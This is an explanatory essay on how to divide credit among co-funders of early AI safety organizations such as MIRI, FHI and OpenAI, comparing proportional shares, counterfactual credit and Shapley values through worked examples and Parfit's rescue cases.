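# Attributing credit among co-funders of early AI safety organizations

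## Who funded early AI safety organizations, and why credit is hard to split

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence, including the danger that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Its first organizations relied mostly on donations. These came from a few technology investors, one large grantmaker and many small donors, and several funders often supported the same organization. Attributing credit among co-funders means working out how much of an organization's achievements to credit to each funder.

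Suppose a new research institute needs at least $1 million to open. Two funders give $500,000 each, and the institute opens and does good work. Each funder can truthfully claim that her gift achieved all of this, because the institute would not have opened without it, so adding the two claims together counts the same work twice.

The claims do not contradict each other, because each funder compares the actual world with one in which only that funder is missing. To find out what the pair achieved, we have to compare the actual world with one that lacks both, and the difference is one institute's worth of good work. According to *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the only mistake is to add the separate claims together. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, is more critical. In his example, two donors each put $1,000 into a project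 that yields 15 units of good, and each claims all 15. He thinks a measure of impact should not allow that, and he points out that counterfactual impact can also give too little credit. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and either would have done so without the other, so neither gets any credit on this measure.

Early AI safety probably includes both cases. In some years an organization may have needed all its backers, and in others several rich donors were watching the same few groups.

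### The backers and what they backed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) started at Oxford in 2005, followed by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started in Massachusetts in 2014, and OpenAI started as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015.

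The online *Timeline of AI safety* lists Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders up to 2012, and Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk as key funders over the following decade. Tallinn funded the widest range of organizations. According to Kahn's (2020) profile of him, *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, he co-founded CSER and FLI, donated to FHI and MIRI, and was an early backer of OpenAI.

| Backer | Where the money came from | Early organizations backed | When |
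|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel | PayPal and venture investing | MIRI; OpenAI at its launch | 2000s to 2015 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Skype, later also cryptocurrency | MIRI, FHI, CSER, FLI, OpenAI | By 2012 and since |
| Elon Musk | PayPal and Tesla | FHI, FLI, OpenAI | From 2015 |
| Open Philanthropy | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures | FLI, MIRI, OpenAI | From 2015 |
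| Vitalik Buterin | The cryptocurrency network Ethereum | MIRI, FLI | From 2017 |
| Small donors | Personal income; in 2017 also cryptocurrency gains | MIRI above all | From 2000 |

These funders did not all give at the same time. Thiel's giving to the field appears to have stopped in 2015, and Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016, so at MIRI Open Philanthropy was closer to a successor to Thiel than a partner. A *seed funder* gave money in the first years that let the organization start or survive. Later funders paid for growth, which they could do only because someone had kept the organization alive.

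Open Philanthropy has called itself Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

### From scarce money to plentiful money

For most of the 2000s, almost no wealthy donors would fund AI safety work. Small donors provided a substantial part of the Singularity Institute's budget. FHI had a university's support and start-up money from James Martin and the Bright Horizons Foundation. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, recalls that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about rapid AI progress even in 2015, when his organization began giving in the field. He adds that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held it back at first.

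By 2018, several large grantmakers had taken up AI safety. None had published how much it planned to spend, but Alex Flint, a private donor, thought their combined money probably exceeded what the existing organizations could use. In his view, choosing a grant had become less about comparing several organizations that needed money and more about checking whether a project met a certain standard. He still saw opportunities for individual donors, mainly at small organizations.

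This affects how much credit a donor deserves. If a donor had decided against giving $100,000 to the Singularity Institute in 2006, probably nobody else would have given it instead, whereas in 2018 another donor quite possibly would have replaced a similar gift. But Flint was describing the field as a whole, and an organization that no large grantmaker liked could be as short of money in 2018 as any had been in 2006.

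Funding was uneven after that. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from a cryptocurrency exchange, entered the field in 2022 and collapsed with the exchange that November. Berger writes that by early 2025 funding and talent had become the main bottlenecks in technical safety research. His organization gave $46 million to that research in 2024 and $157 million in 2025.

One donor now gives far more than any other. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), in its update of November 1, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for 2025 at $409 million, against $60 million for the next largest, the advisory group Longview Philanthropy. Manifund, itself a small grantmaking platform, says its numbers are often best guesses from public information, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter much. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on the Effective Altruism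 Forum, compares Coefficient's position in some fields to a monopsony, a market with a single buyer, but acknowledges that AI safety has several other funders. Organizations still draw on more than one funder. The research group FAR.AI announced its commitments for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), and its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money.

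### The basic terms

A funder's *counterfactual credit* is the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without that funder, accounting for how the other funders would have responded. If an institute produced ten good papers and would have produced seven without one funder's grant, that funder gets credit for three papers.

The clause about how others respond is the most important part of that definition, and it is easy to overlook. The other funders were watching, so without a given gift, some would have given more and some less. Deleting that gift from the accounts while leaving every other gift unchanged is therefore a different comparison, and *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* warns specifically against confusing the two.

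*Funging* is one funder giving less because another has given, so that a gift adds less than its face value to the recipient's budget. If one funder gives $400,000 and a second then cuts a planned gift from $500,000 to $200,000, the recipient is only $100,000 better off. *The fungibility question*, by GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose partnership with Good Ventures grew into Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with a wedding list. Once great-aunt Sally has bought the couple a toaster, you won't buy them another. You will still spend the money on something, just as the second funder will still use its $300,000, and any good that money does elsewhere counts toward the first funder's credit.

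*Leverage* is the opposite effect, in which one funder's gift causes another to give more to the same recipient. If a $400,000 gift persuades a second funder to add $200,000, the recipient gains $600,000, but the first funder's credit should exclude the good the $200,000 would have done elsewhere. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives an example in which a charity buys $5,000 worth of pills, which causes a government to spend another $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its money on something that saved 250 lives, so the charity's credit is 750 lives.

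*Room for more funding* is the further amount an organization could use well in a given period. An institute that has raised $1.5 million and could use $2 million well this year has room for $500,000. Each additional dollar usually does somewhat less than the one before, and Effective Altruism Concepts' *Room for more funding* makes clear that whether an organization still has room depends on how steep a decline the definition allows. Two funders can therefore agree about an organization's prospects and still disagree about whether it has room. Funging is more likely when little room remains, because a funder who sees the gap closing has good reason to move money elsewhere.

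### What people use credit for

A funder deciding where to give next needs to know what the gift would change. Shares of past credit are a poor guide to that effect and can overstate or understate it. In a discussion under *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, its author imagines a $2 action that tips a large project into success and secures $1 billion in benefits. Someone who takes one billionth of the credit would count $1 of benefit against the $2 cost and decide not to act, so the $1 billion in benefits would be lost.

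Splitting credit can lead to the opposite error, as in the philosopher Derek Parfit's First Rescue Mission, which Carter poses to readers of *Philosophy Now* in *Dilemmas*. Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing together can raise the lift that saves them. One of the four could instead save ten other people alone, and a fifth person would then take the empty place. A rescuer who splits credit equally gets 25 lives for staying and 10 for leaving, so the rescuer stays and ten people die needlessly. A donor makes the same error by paying for a celebrated institute that somebody else would gladly have funded.

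Judging a funder's record is different from assigning counterfactual credit, because the point is usually to decide whether to trust the funder's judgment again. Someone who picked out MIRI in its first years may deserve little counterfactual credit, if another donor was waiting, but may still have shown unusual foresight. What the funder could have known at the time also matters. Berger describes a first grant of $250,000, in 2019, to a student side project that became MATS, now one of the field's main training programs. He says that many of his organization's most important grantees did not look especially promising at the start. That is believable, but he was writing in a chief executive's letter, where successes are likely to be featured. A fair record would also include the side projects that never grew.

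Credit is also used to thank people, and sometimes to reward them. People who divide credit for this purpose want shares that sum to the whole, and they have several rules to choose from. Claims that add up to twice the result would mean paying out the same prize money twice, and if they add up to nothing, as with Newton and Leibniz, nobody gets thanked for work that somebody had to do. The funders can divide only part of the credit between them, because an institute with no researchers achieves nothing, however generous its funders are.

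### What to record about each gift

Answering any of these questions requires more than a list of names and dollar amounts. For every gift, the record also needs to show who owned the money, who chose the recipient, when the money arrived, and what conditions came with it.

Donors often let someone else choose which grants their money funds. From 2017, Tallinn gave partly through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a *regrantor*, meaning an organization that receives a donor's money and chooses who gets it next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took over that role in 2019. In its main round for 2026, the fund recommended $63.13 million in grants, chosen by twelve part-time recommenders. Tallinn is paying $34.10 million of this and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Moskovitz and Tuna are also the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. Whether "another funder" would have stepped in for one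 of these grants therefore depends partly on whether a different committee spending Moskovitz's money counts as another funder. Regranting can also lead to double counting. A grant from Coefficient Giving to the training organization BlueDot Impact can be counted again when BlueDot gives the money away, and Manifund warns that some of the money in its own table is repeated in this way.

Dates matter because funders can announce money before they pay it. Manifund cites a September 2026 press report that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced commitments of $815 million across all its programs and had paid out nearly $200 million. Funders can reverse a decision, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did in 2026 when it publicly withdrew a recommendation within days of publishing it. The value of a cryptocurrency gift also depends on the date. Kahn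 reports that Tallinn gave the London company Faculty AI 350 units of Ether in January 2018, worth about $434,000 at the time. The company kept most of his cryptocurrency, so its eventual value depended on when the company sold it.

Conditions are the easiest of the four to lose, and they can change who deserves credit. When the grantmaking platform Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, its tentative list of funders showed $10 million from Tallinn on condition that other funders put in $10 million. Taken literally, that condition lets the others say that each of their dollars brought in one of his, and lets him say the same about theirs. GiveWell (2011) gave the extreme example of a charity that asks 50 million people for $1 each, with every gift contingent on all the rest, so that each donor can claim leverage of 50 million to one. GiveWell worried that funders would attach conditions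 to gifts they intended to make anyway, in order to draw in other people's money. The terms of Tallinn's pledge don't show whether he would have given his $10 million regardless. If so, the donors who met his condition added only their own money. If not, they also added his, minus the value of whatever he would have done with it instead.

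## Three ways to calculate each funder's share

Crediting Tallinn's conditional $10 million properly requires guessing what he would have done with it otherwise. The rules for dividing credit differ mainly in how much of this guessing they require. A proportional share requires none, because it uses only what each funder paid. Counterfactual credit requires a guess about what would have happened without a given funder, and the Shapley value requires a similar guess for every possible combination of funders.

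We can compare the three methods using an invented organization whose work did 100 units of good. A seed funder, S, gave it $100,000 in its first years, and nobody else would have. A later funder, L1, gave $900,000, and without money on that scale the organization would have achieved nothing. Another possible funder, L2, gave nothing but would have given the $900,000 in L1's place with probability q. This q is the *replacement probability*, the chance that another funder would have paid if the actual one had not. Estimating q is a separate problem, so for now we assume a value.

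### Proportional share and counterfactual credit

A *proportional share* is credit divided according to the dollars each funder gave:

proportional share = total value × (this funder's dollars ÷ all dollars given)

S gave a tenth of the money, so it gets 10. L1 gets 90 and L2 gets 0. These shares don't depend on q.

The other two rules need some notation. Let v(group) be the value the organization would have produced if only the funders in that group had been around. Then:

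counterfactual credit of a funder = v(everyone) − v(everyone except that funder)

Without S there is no organization, so S gets 100. Without L1, L2 steps in with probability q, so the expected value is 100q and L1's credit is 100 − 100q. Without L2 nothing changes, so L2 gets 0. If L2 was certain to step in (q = 1), the credits for S, L1 and L2 are 100, 0 and 0. If q = 0.3, they are 100, 70 and 0, which sum to 170 for an organization worth 100.

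### The Shapley value

The *Shapley value* is a funder's average added value over every order in which the funders could have joined. In each order, a funder's added value is the amount by which their joining raises the value of the group already there. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed the measure in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players can win by cooperating.

The calculation starts from a table of group values:

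| Funders available | Value of the organization |
|---|---|
| Nobody, or any one funder alone | 0 |
| L1 and L2 | 0 |
| S and L1 | 100 |
| S and L2 | 100q |
| S, L1 and L2 | 100 |

Three funders can arrive in six orders:

| Order of joining | S adds | L1 adds | L2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, L1, L2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| S, L2, L1 | 0 | 100 − 100q | 100q |
| L1, S, L2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| L1, L2, S | 100 | 0 | 0 |
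| L2, S, L1 | 100q | 100 − 100q | 0 |
| L2, L1, S | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 50 + 16.7q | 50 − 33.3q | 16.7q |

Each row shows what a funder adds to a particular group, and the average covers all the groups she could have joined. The orders are not meant as history. S actually came first, and L1 could hardly have funded an organization that did not exist yet.

Many orders repeat the same comparison, so the usual formula collects them:

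Shapley value of funder i = the sum, over every group K that excludes i, of [k! × (n − k − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(K with i) − v(K)]

n is the number of funders, k is the number in group K, and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, with 0! equal to 1. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of K arrive before funder i. With three funders, it is 1/3 when K has no members or two, and 1/6 when K has one. L1 adds value to only two groups. It adds 100 to S alone, with weight 1/6, and 100 − 100q to S and L2 together, with weight 1/3. At q = 0.3, L1's share is 16.7 + 23.3 = 40.

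| Rule | S | L1 | L2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share, any q | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Counterfactual credit, q = 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Counterfactual credit, q = 0.3 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 170 |
| Counterfactual credit, q = 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley value, q = 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley value, q = 0.3 | 55 | 40 | 5 | 100 |
| Shapley value, q = 1 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 100 |

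The three rules would agree if each dollar did the same amount of good regardless of what the other funders gave, and if no funder would have replaced another's gift. In that case, if each $10,000 bought one unit of value, all three would give 10, 90 and 0. They differ here because S's small gift was indispensable and L1's large one may not have been.

A contribution's size affects its Shapley value only through what it makes possible. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, illustrates this with a parliament of 100 seats, where two parties have 46 seats each, one has 5, and three have one each. Any two of the three largest parties can form a majority, so each of them gets a third of the power, including the party with 5 seats. The single-seat parties never turn a losing group into a winning one, so they get nothing.

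### The axioms behind the formula

Shapley derived his formula from requirements, or axioms, that a fair division should meet. Serrano lists four. The shares must sum to the total. Contributors who add the same amount to every group must get equal shares. A contributor who adds nothing to any group must get nothing. The fourth axiom, additivity, applies when the same funders support two separate projects whose combined value is the sum of their individual values. Each funder's share of the combined credit must then equal the sum of its shares for the two projects. Shapley proved that exactly one formula meets all four axioms.

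Sempere wrongly describes additivity as "order indifference", meaning that it doesn't matter who comes first. This mistake is common in discussions of the Shapley value among donors. The table of group values already ignores order, because each value depends on who is in the group and not on when they arrived. Counterfactual credit and equal splitting also ignore order, so order indifference cannot be what singles out the Shapley formula. Sempere's accompanying equation is close to correct, but the two things it adds should be separate cases, not successive steps in the same case.

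The worry behind the phrase is reasonable. In one of his examples, a donor, Alice, waits until Bob has paid, takes his money as given, and claims all the credit. L1 could do the same to S by using only the first row of the table of orders, where S adds 0 and L1 adds 100. Averaging over all the orders removes the advantage of contributing late.

Additivity lets us handle uncertainty about q. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, explains this with a cricket match whose stakes depend on the toss. If we calculate each player's share for a won toss and for a lost one, then average the two by their probabilities, we get the same answer as if we had averaged the stakes first. A 30% chance that L2 would have stepped in is likewise a mixture of a world where q = 1 and a world where q = 0. For S, 0.3 × 66.7 + 0.7 × 50 = 55, which is what the table gives directly. So we can enter an expected value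 in the table of groups instead of working through each possible world.

The rule that contributors who add nothing get no credit doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Sempere suggests we could derive it from them. An equal split satisfies those three, since it sums to the total, treats equal contributors equally and is additive. But at q = 0 it would give L2 a third of the credit even though L2 adds nothing.

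Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to defend as a matter of fairness. Serrano thinks it has less moral content than the others and mainly keeps the calculation simple. But in 1985, the game theorist H. P. Young derived the same formula without it. He replaced both additivity and the rule about contributors who add nothing with a single requirement, that a player's share should depend only on what she adds to each group. Only the Shapley value satisfies this requirement and the two remaining axioms. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the original axioms don't have to be applied to every possible game, only to the case at hand and to games built from its smaller parts.

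### Why a funder who paid nothing gets credit

L2 kept its $900,000 but still gets a Shapley value of 16.7 at q = 1. All of this value comes from the order S, L2, L1. L2 "joins" by being available to pay, and in this order its availability adds 100q. L1 then adds only what L2 could not have been relied on to provide.

As q rises from 0 to 1, L1's share falls by 33.3. Half of that goes to L2 and half to S, which gains because it no longer depends on one particular partner.

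Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, gets the same numbers from a market for gloves. A pair sells for $1 and an odd glove is worthless. When one trader has a left glove and two traders have a right glove each, the owner of the left glove gets $0.667 and the others get $0.167 each, even though one of their gloves will go unsold. Ordinary competition would push the price of right gloves to zero because there are too many of them, but the Shapley value still gives their owners something for their bargaining power. With eight right gloves, the owner of the left one gets $0.889 and each of the others gets $0.014. So if eight later funders had all been certain to pay, S would get 88.9, and L1 would get 1.4 for its $900,000, the same as each of the seven who didn't pay.

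Bargaining power is a natural basis for sharing a profit, but it seems a much odder one for thanking donors after the fact. Whether L2's share makes sense therefore depends on what the credit is for.

### Over-counting and under-counting

The institute, which needed both its funders to open, and calculus, which needed only one of its two inventors, are the two extreme cases. Suppose two funders support a project whose result is worth 100. Their separate counterfactual credits add up to 200 if the project needed both funders, and to 0 if either would have been enough. Each funder's Shapley value is 50 in both cases, so those shares alone don't show whether losing one funder would have ended the project or made no difference.

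One expression covers both extremes and everything between them:

sum of the counterfactual credits − total value = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B)

Funders' counterfactual credits add up to more than their joint impact when they achieve more together than they would have separately, and to less when they would have duplicated each other's efforts. For two funders, the Shapley value corrects this by subtracting half of the excess from each funder's credit, or adding half of the shortfall.

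Funging leads to under-counting. In Sempere's example, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity, pays $1 million for a distribution of bednets. If AMF had paid nothing, DFID, then the British government's aid department, would have paid $500,000. We assume that DFID has no other use for this money. AMF's counterfactual credit is $500,000 and DFID's is zero, which leaves half of the $1 million result uncredited. The Shapley value averages what each funder adds across the two possible orders. If AMF comes first, it adds $1 million and DFID adds nothing, and if DFID comes first, each adds $500,000. AMF's share is therefore $750,000 and DFID's is $250,000.

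Sempere also works out a version in which DFID spends its $500,000 on something half as valuable as bednets, making the combined result worth $1.25 million. AMF's counterfactual credit is then $750,000 and DFID's is $250,000, while their Shapley values are $875,000 and $375,000. In the other version, $750,000 and $250,000 are the Shapley values, so anyone who quotes these figures should state which assumption they rest on. The example is only an illustration. When GiveWell looked at real cases, it concluded in 2016 that AMF was mostly not displacing other money for bednets.

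Leverage has the opposite effect. If AMF's $1 million draws in $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have spent it on something half as valuable, AMF's counterfactual credit is $1.2 million and the Gates Foundation's is $400,000. Together they get $1.6 million of credit for a result worth $1.4 million. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000, which add up to $1.4 million.

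With three or more funders, both errors can occur at once. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, points out that the amounts each player adds to all the others do not generally sum to the total. At q = 1, the counterfactual credits of S, L1 and L2 sum to exactly 100 only because two errors cancel. The organization needed both seed money and later money, which pushes the sum up, and L1 and L2 could replace each other, which pushes it down. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that the credits are free of double counting.

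### Applying the method to a real organization

For a real organization, most of the work is building the table of group values, which starts with a list of players. The list should include everyone who paid and everyone who might have paid if one of them had not. Including a funder who would never have given does no harm, because it adds nothing to any group, gets a share of zero and leaves the other shares unchanged. Omitting a serious candidate can distort them. Without L2 on the list, S and L1 get 50 each, however likely L2 was to step in.

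The next decision is which funders to count as one. Suppose L1 and L2 are two committees spending one donor's money. At q = 1, they get 16.7 each as separate players, or 33.3 in all, but 50 as one player. The counterfactual credit changes even more, from zero for each committee to 100 for the donor. *Understanding Shapley Values with Venn Diagrams* describes a similar effect when three people share the cost of some software. Alice and Bob owe $5.50 and $6.50 as separate buyers, but $9.50 in total as one buyer.

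Splitting a player can matter just as much. Sempere imagines a government that vaccinates 3 million people and a charity whose reminders bring in another 500,000. If the government is a single player, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations. If we split the government into ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's credit falls to about 45,000, even though everyone has acted the same way. We can't choose between these lists on mathematical grounds alone. For our purpose, a sensible unit is whoever could have independently decided to withhold the money. Two committees of one donor would then usually count as one player, and two friends who happened to give in the same year would count as two.

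The list could also include researchers and founders. If nobody could have replaced the founding team, it would be a fourth player, as indispensable as S. At q = 1, S and the team would each get 41.7, and L1 and L2 would each get 8.3. S's share was 66.7 when the list contained only funders, so shares from the two kinds of list are not very comparable.

The table doubles in size with each added player. Counting the empty group, three players form 8 groups, five form 32, and ten form 1,024. An indispensable funder simplifies the table, because every group without that funder has a value of zero. Sempere has built an online calculator for the averaging, and for a long list of players one can average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. Checking that the shares sum to the total can catch errors. In another of Sempere's examples, an employer and seven equally qualified applicants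 for one job divide 100 units of value. He gives the employer 85.71 and each applicant 2.38, but these shares sum to 102.4. They would be right for six applicants. With seven, the employer's share is 87.5 and each applicant's is about 1.8.

To fill in the table, we estimate what the organization would have achieved with only the funders in each group, acting as they would have if no one else had funded it. Shapley defined a group's value slightly differently, as what the group can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. Funders rarely try to sabotage each other's grantees, so we can usually treat funders outside the group as absent.

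Each entry is an expected value, so one number can combine several possibilities. If there was a 50% chance that L2 would have paid for a smaller organization worth 60, the entry for S and L2 is 30. A 30% chance of a full replacement gives the same entry and therefore the same shares.

The entry for S alone may be higher than the zero we gave it, because an organization that fails to find a large donor may carry on with a smaller staff. Suppose S's $100,000 would have sustained a small group whose work was worth 20. With q = 0.3, the entry for S and L2 becomes 44 (a 30% chance of 100 and a 70% chance of 20). S's Shapley value rises from 55 to 64, L1's falls from 40 to 32, and L2's falls from 5 to 4. L1's counterfactual credit falls from 70 to 56.

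A range is usually better than a single figure, because nobody will know q precisely. If the evidence places q between 0.3 and 0.8, then in the original example L1's counterfactual credit is between 20 and 70, and its Shapley value is between 23.3 and 40. The Shapley range is narrower because averaging reduces the effect of q. Each increase of 0.1 in q lowers L1's counterfactual credit by 10 but its Shapley value by only 3.3. The narrower range is no reason to prefer the Shapley value, because both calculations involve the same uncertainty about L2.

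The shares at each end of the ranges also form a set. S's Shapley value is 55 when L1's is 40, and 63.3 when L1's is 23.3, so taking the highest figure for each would credit the two of them with 103.3 out of 100. The safest way to report the result is to give the complete set of shares at each end, along with the table of group values so that readers can change any entry they disagree with.

Our assumption that nobody would have replaced S matters far more than the exact value of q. Suppose another seed funder would certainly have replaced S, just as L2 would have replaced L1 at q = 1. All four players then have a Shapley value of 25, and S's counterfactual credit drops from 100 to zero.

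## Which calculation suits which question

The three rules credit S, the seed funder in our example, with anything from 10 to 100 units for the same $100,000 gift. The right figure depends on what we use it for. Most of the published argument concerns donors deciding where to give next. Sempere wants these donors to maximize their Shapley value, and his critics want them to maximize the difference their own gift makes.

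### The case for sharing credit

Alice and Bob are the two donors who each put $1,000 into a project worth 15 and each claim all 15. Sempere argues that they could have produced 20 by each funding a separate, smaller project worth 10. A donor who looks only at counterfactual credit still prefers the joint project, because it gives her credit for 15 rather than 10. Her Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the smaller one, so two donors who maximize Shapley value choose the smaller projects and produce 20. Sempere also gives a version with twenty people, who can either be indispensable parts of a project worth 100 or each do something worth 10 alone. If they all maximize counterfactual credit, they choose the joint project, although they would have produced 200 separately.

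The example depends on what Bob would have done without Alice. Counterfactual credit is supposed to account for other people's responses, and Bob is very unlikely to have left $1,000 in a project that needed $2,000. He would have funded a smaller project and produced 10. Alice's credit for the joint project is then only 5, so she prefers a smaller project of her own. She gets credit for 15 only if Bob can't move his money, and in that case she is right to stay, because leaving would cut the total from 15 to 10. Rohin Shah, who devised the example in a discussion of *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, accepted that a perfect counterfactual calculation would handle it correctly, but objected that the calculations organizations actually make are far from perfect.

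Manheim (2023) makes a similar complaint about effective altruism in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. Its donors say they save a life for about $5,000 by buying bednets, but health officials collected the malaria data, someone else paid for the distribution, local partners handed out the nets, and families had to use them. Manheim thinks donors who ignore these contributions try to shift costs onto other funders when they should be working with them.

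Sempere's example shows how large the overstatement can be. If four parties each spend $5,000 to save one life, each can claim to have saved a life for $5,000, though the full cost is $20,000. Dividing the credit by four gives the correct average cost. But a donor considering one more gift also needs to know which costs will recur, and some may not. Sempere's four parties include GiveWell, which did the research, and the philosopher Peter Singer, who popularized the idea, and neither has to repeat that work for each additional life. Similarly, L1 doesn't have to pay S's $100,000 in seed money again.

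Manheim also worries that counterfactual reasoning can prevent good projects from starting. Suppose three teams could each try to develop a vaccine, with independent 50% chances of success. If all three try, each team has a 12.5% chance of making a difference, because it must succeed while the other two fail. If a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2, each team expects to add 1 at a cost of 2. If all three therefore stay out, nobody makes a vaccine, although one team working alone would have an expected net gain of 2.

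A commenter on Manheim's essay replied that 12.5% is the right figure only for a team that knows the other two will go ahead. Splitting credit by Shapley value doesn't solve the problem either. If all three teams try, the expected gain is 1 (87.5% of 8, minus 6). Each team's share is a third of that, which is still positive, so all three try, even though the total expected gain would be 2 if only one or two did. The commenter proposed that the teams talk and agree how many should try.

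### Projects that someone else would fund

Critics of the Shapley value describe a donor with $5,000 and two options. One project would save three lives, but it can't use more than $5,000 and another donor is 99.9% certain to fund it anyway. The other would save one life, and nobody else will fund it. Either donor could pay for the first project alone, so our donor's Shapley value for funding it is about 1.5 lives, compared with 1 for the second project. But the first gift adds only 0.003 lives in expectation, while the second adds one.

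The objection assumes that the other donor has no good use for the money our donor spares him. If he would use it to save a life elsewhere, the two options are almost equally good.

Parfit raised the same problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". He imagines someone who could save either one person's life or another person's arm. If she doesn't save the life, somebody else certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm. Parfit says she should save the arm.

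The mine rescue comes from the same chapter. Four people are enough to raise the lift, and a fifth can either join them or save ten people elsewhere. Parfit uses the case to test whether we can repair the idea that each person produces an equal share of a joint result. If all five go to the mine, each gets a share of 20 lives. But by joining, the fifth person lowers each of the other four shares from 25 to 20, a total loss of 20 lives. Once she subtracts that loss from her own share, her contribution is zero. She should therefore save the ten people elsewhere, which is the right answer.

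This repair fails in his Second Rescue Mission. Only four rescuers are available, and saving the hundred miners takes all of them, but one of the four could save fifty other people alone. Her share at the mine is 25 lives, so she leaves, and fifty more people die than if she had stayed. To get the right answer, she has to add the 75 lives by which she raises the others' shares, for a total of 100. Each of the others can also claim all 100, so these totals are no longer shares. Parfit concludes that we should drop the shares and do whatever leads to the most lives being saved.

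John Halstead, in *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, applies similar reasoning to an election decided by one vote. The better candidate is worth $10 billion and gets 10 million votes, so an equal share is $1,000 per voter. Halstead multiplies this share by a one-in-a-million chance of casting the deciding vote and gets a tenth of a cent, which would make voting pointless. The counterfactual calculation multiplies the full $10 billion by the same chance and gives $10,000. (His essay says $1,000, which would be right for a chance of one in ten million.) But a commenter pointed out that there is no reason to multiply a share by the chance of being decisive. A share of $1,000 is more than enough to justify five minutes' work, so Halstead's objection is weaker than Parfit's.

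Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, answers Parfit by putting all of a rescuer's options into one table of group values. For the first mine rescue, he enters 100 for any group of four and 10 for any smaller group that includes the rescuer. For all five people, he enters 110 if she goes elsewhere and 100 if she stays. Her Shapley value is then 28 if she goes and 26 if she stays. In the Second Rescue Mission, the same method gives her 62.5 for staying and 50 for leaving. The method also works for the donor with $5,000, as long as the table assumes that he would fund the popular project if he were the only donor. His Shapley value is then 2 for the neglected project and 1.5 for the popular one.

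This works because, with n people, the total that everyone achieves together enters each person's Shapley value with a weight of 1/n. If the rescuer's choice changes that total and nothing else in the table, her Shapley value rises by 1/n of any improvement. With five people, saving ten extra lives raised it by 2. She therefore always prefers the option with the highest total, but she could have found it by comparing the totals directly. A donor can choose badly by calculating Shapley values one project at a time. Including every option avoids this, but it takes more work than Parfit's rule and leads to the same choice.

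### Does maximizing each share maximize the total?

In his 2019 essay, Sempere makes the stronger claim that donors together get the most good for their money if each of them maximizes Shapley value per dollar. His informal proof assumes that donors have fixed budgets, which they can divide among projects as they like. He first treats each dollar as a separate agent and supposes that the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar get funded first. He then says that real donors, who each control many dollars, would distribute the money the same way, because the Shapley value doesn't depend on who comes first.

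Funding the best projects first requires someone to track which projects already have money and recalculate after each gift. Choosing projects by Shapley value can also lower the total value produced. Suppose calculus is worth 100, another discovery is worth 10, and Newton and Leibniz each have time for only one. Each gets a Shapley value of 50 if both work on calculus, and neither could get more than 10 from the other discovery. If each chooses the higher Shapley value, they both invent calculus and produce 100, when they could have produced 110 by working on different discoveries.

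The second step requires shares to stay the same when we group dollars into donors. Ignoring order doesn't guarantee that. In Sempere's own example, splitting a government into ten agencies changes the shares.

The proof still fails when every option is put into one table. Suppose Alice and Bob have both chosen the joint project, which produces 15, and either could have produced 10 alone. Alice's Shapley value is 7.5. If she switches to a smaller project and Bob doesn't, the total falls to 10 and her Shapley value falls to 5. So she stays, Bob stays for the same reason, and the total remains 15. With the full table, Alice no longer has a reason to abandon Bob, but the Shapley value also loses the advantage it had in Sempere's original example.

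Game theorists have studied this problem more generally. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no participant can do better by changing only her own choice. The *price of anarchy* measures how far the worst equilibrium falls short of the best possible total. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) derives the price of anarchy for Shapley shares and for marginal contributions, which are counterfactual credits with everyone else's choices held fixed. Neither rule guarantees the best total. Giving every participant the total as a goal doesn't help either, because it has the same price of anarchy as marginal contributions (*When Smoothness is Not Enough*, 2019).

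One advantage of the Shapley value is that it can guarantee that an equilibrium always exists. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) shows that, among rules whose shares must sum to the total, only the Shapley value and its weighted versions can do this. Marginal contributions also guarantee an equilibrium, but they don't sum to the total. However, *Compensation Design* (2026) finds that the Shapley guarantee can fail when participants have private costs, as donors usually do because they have other uses for their money.

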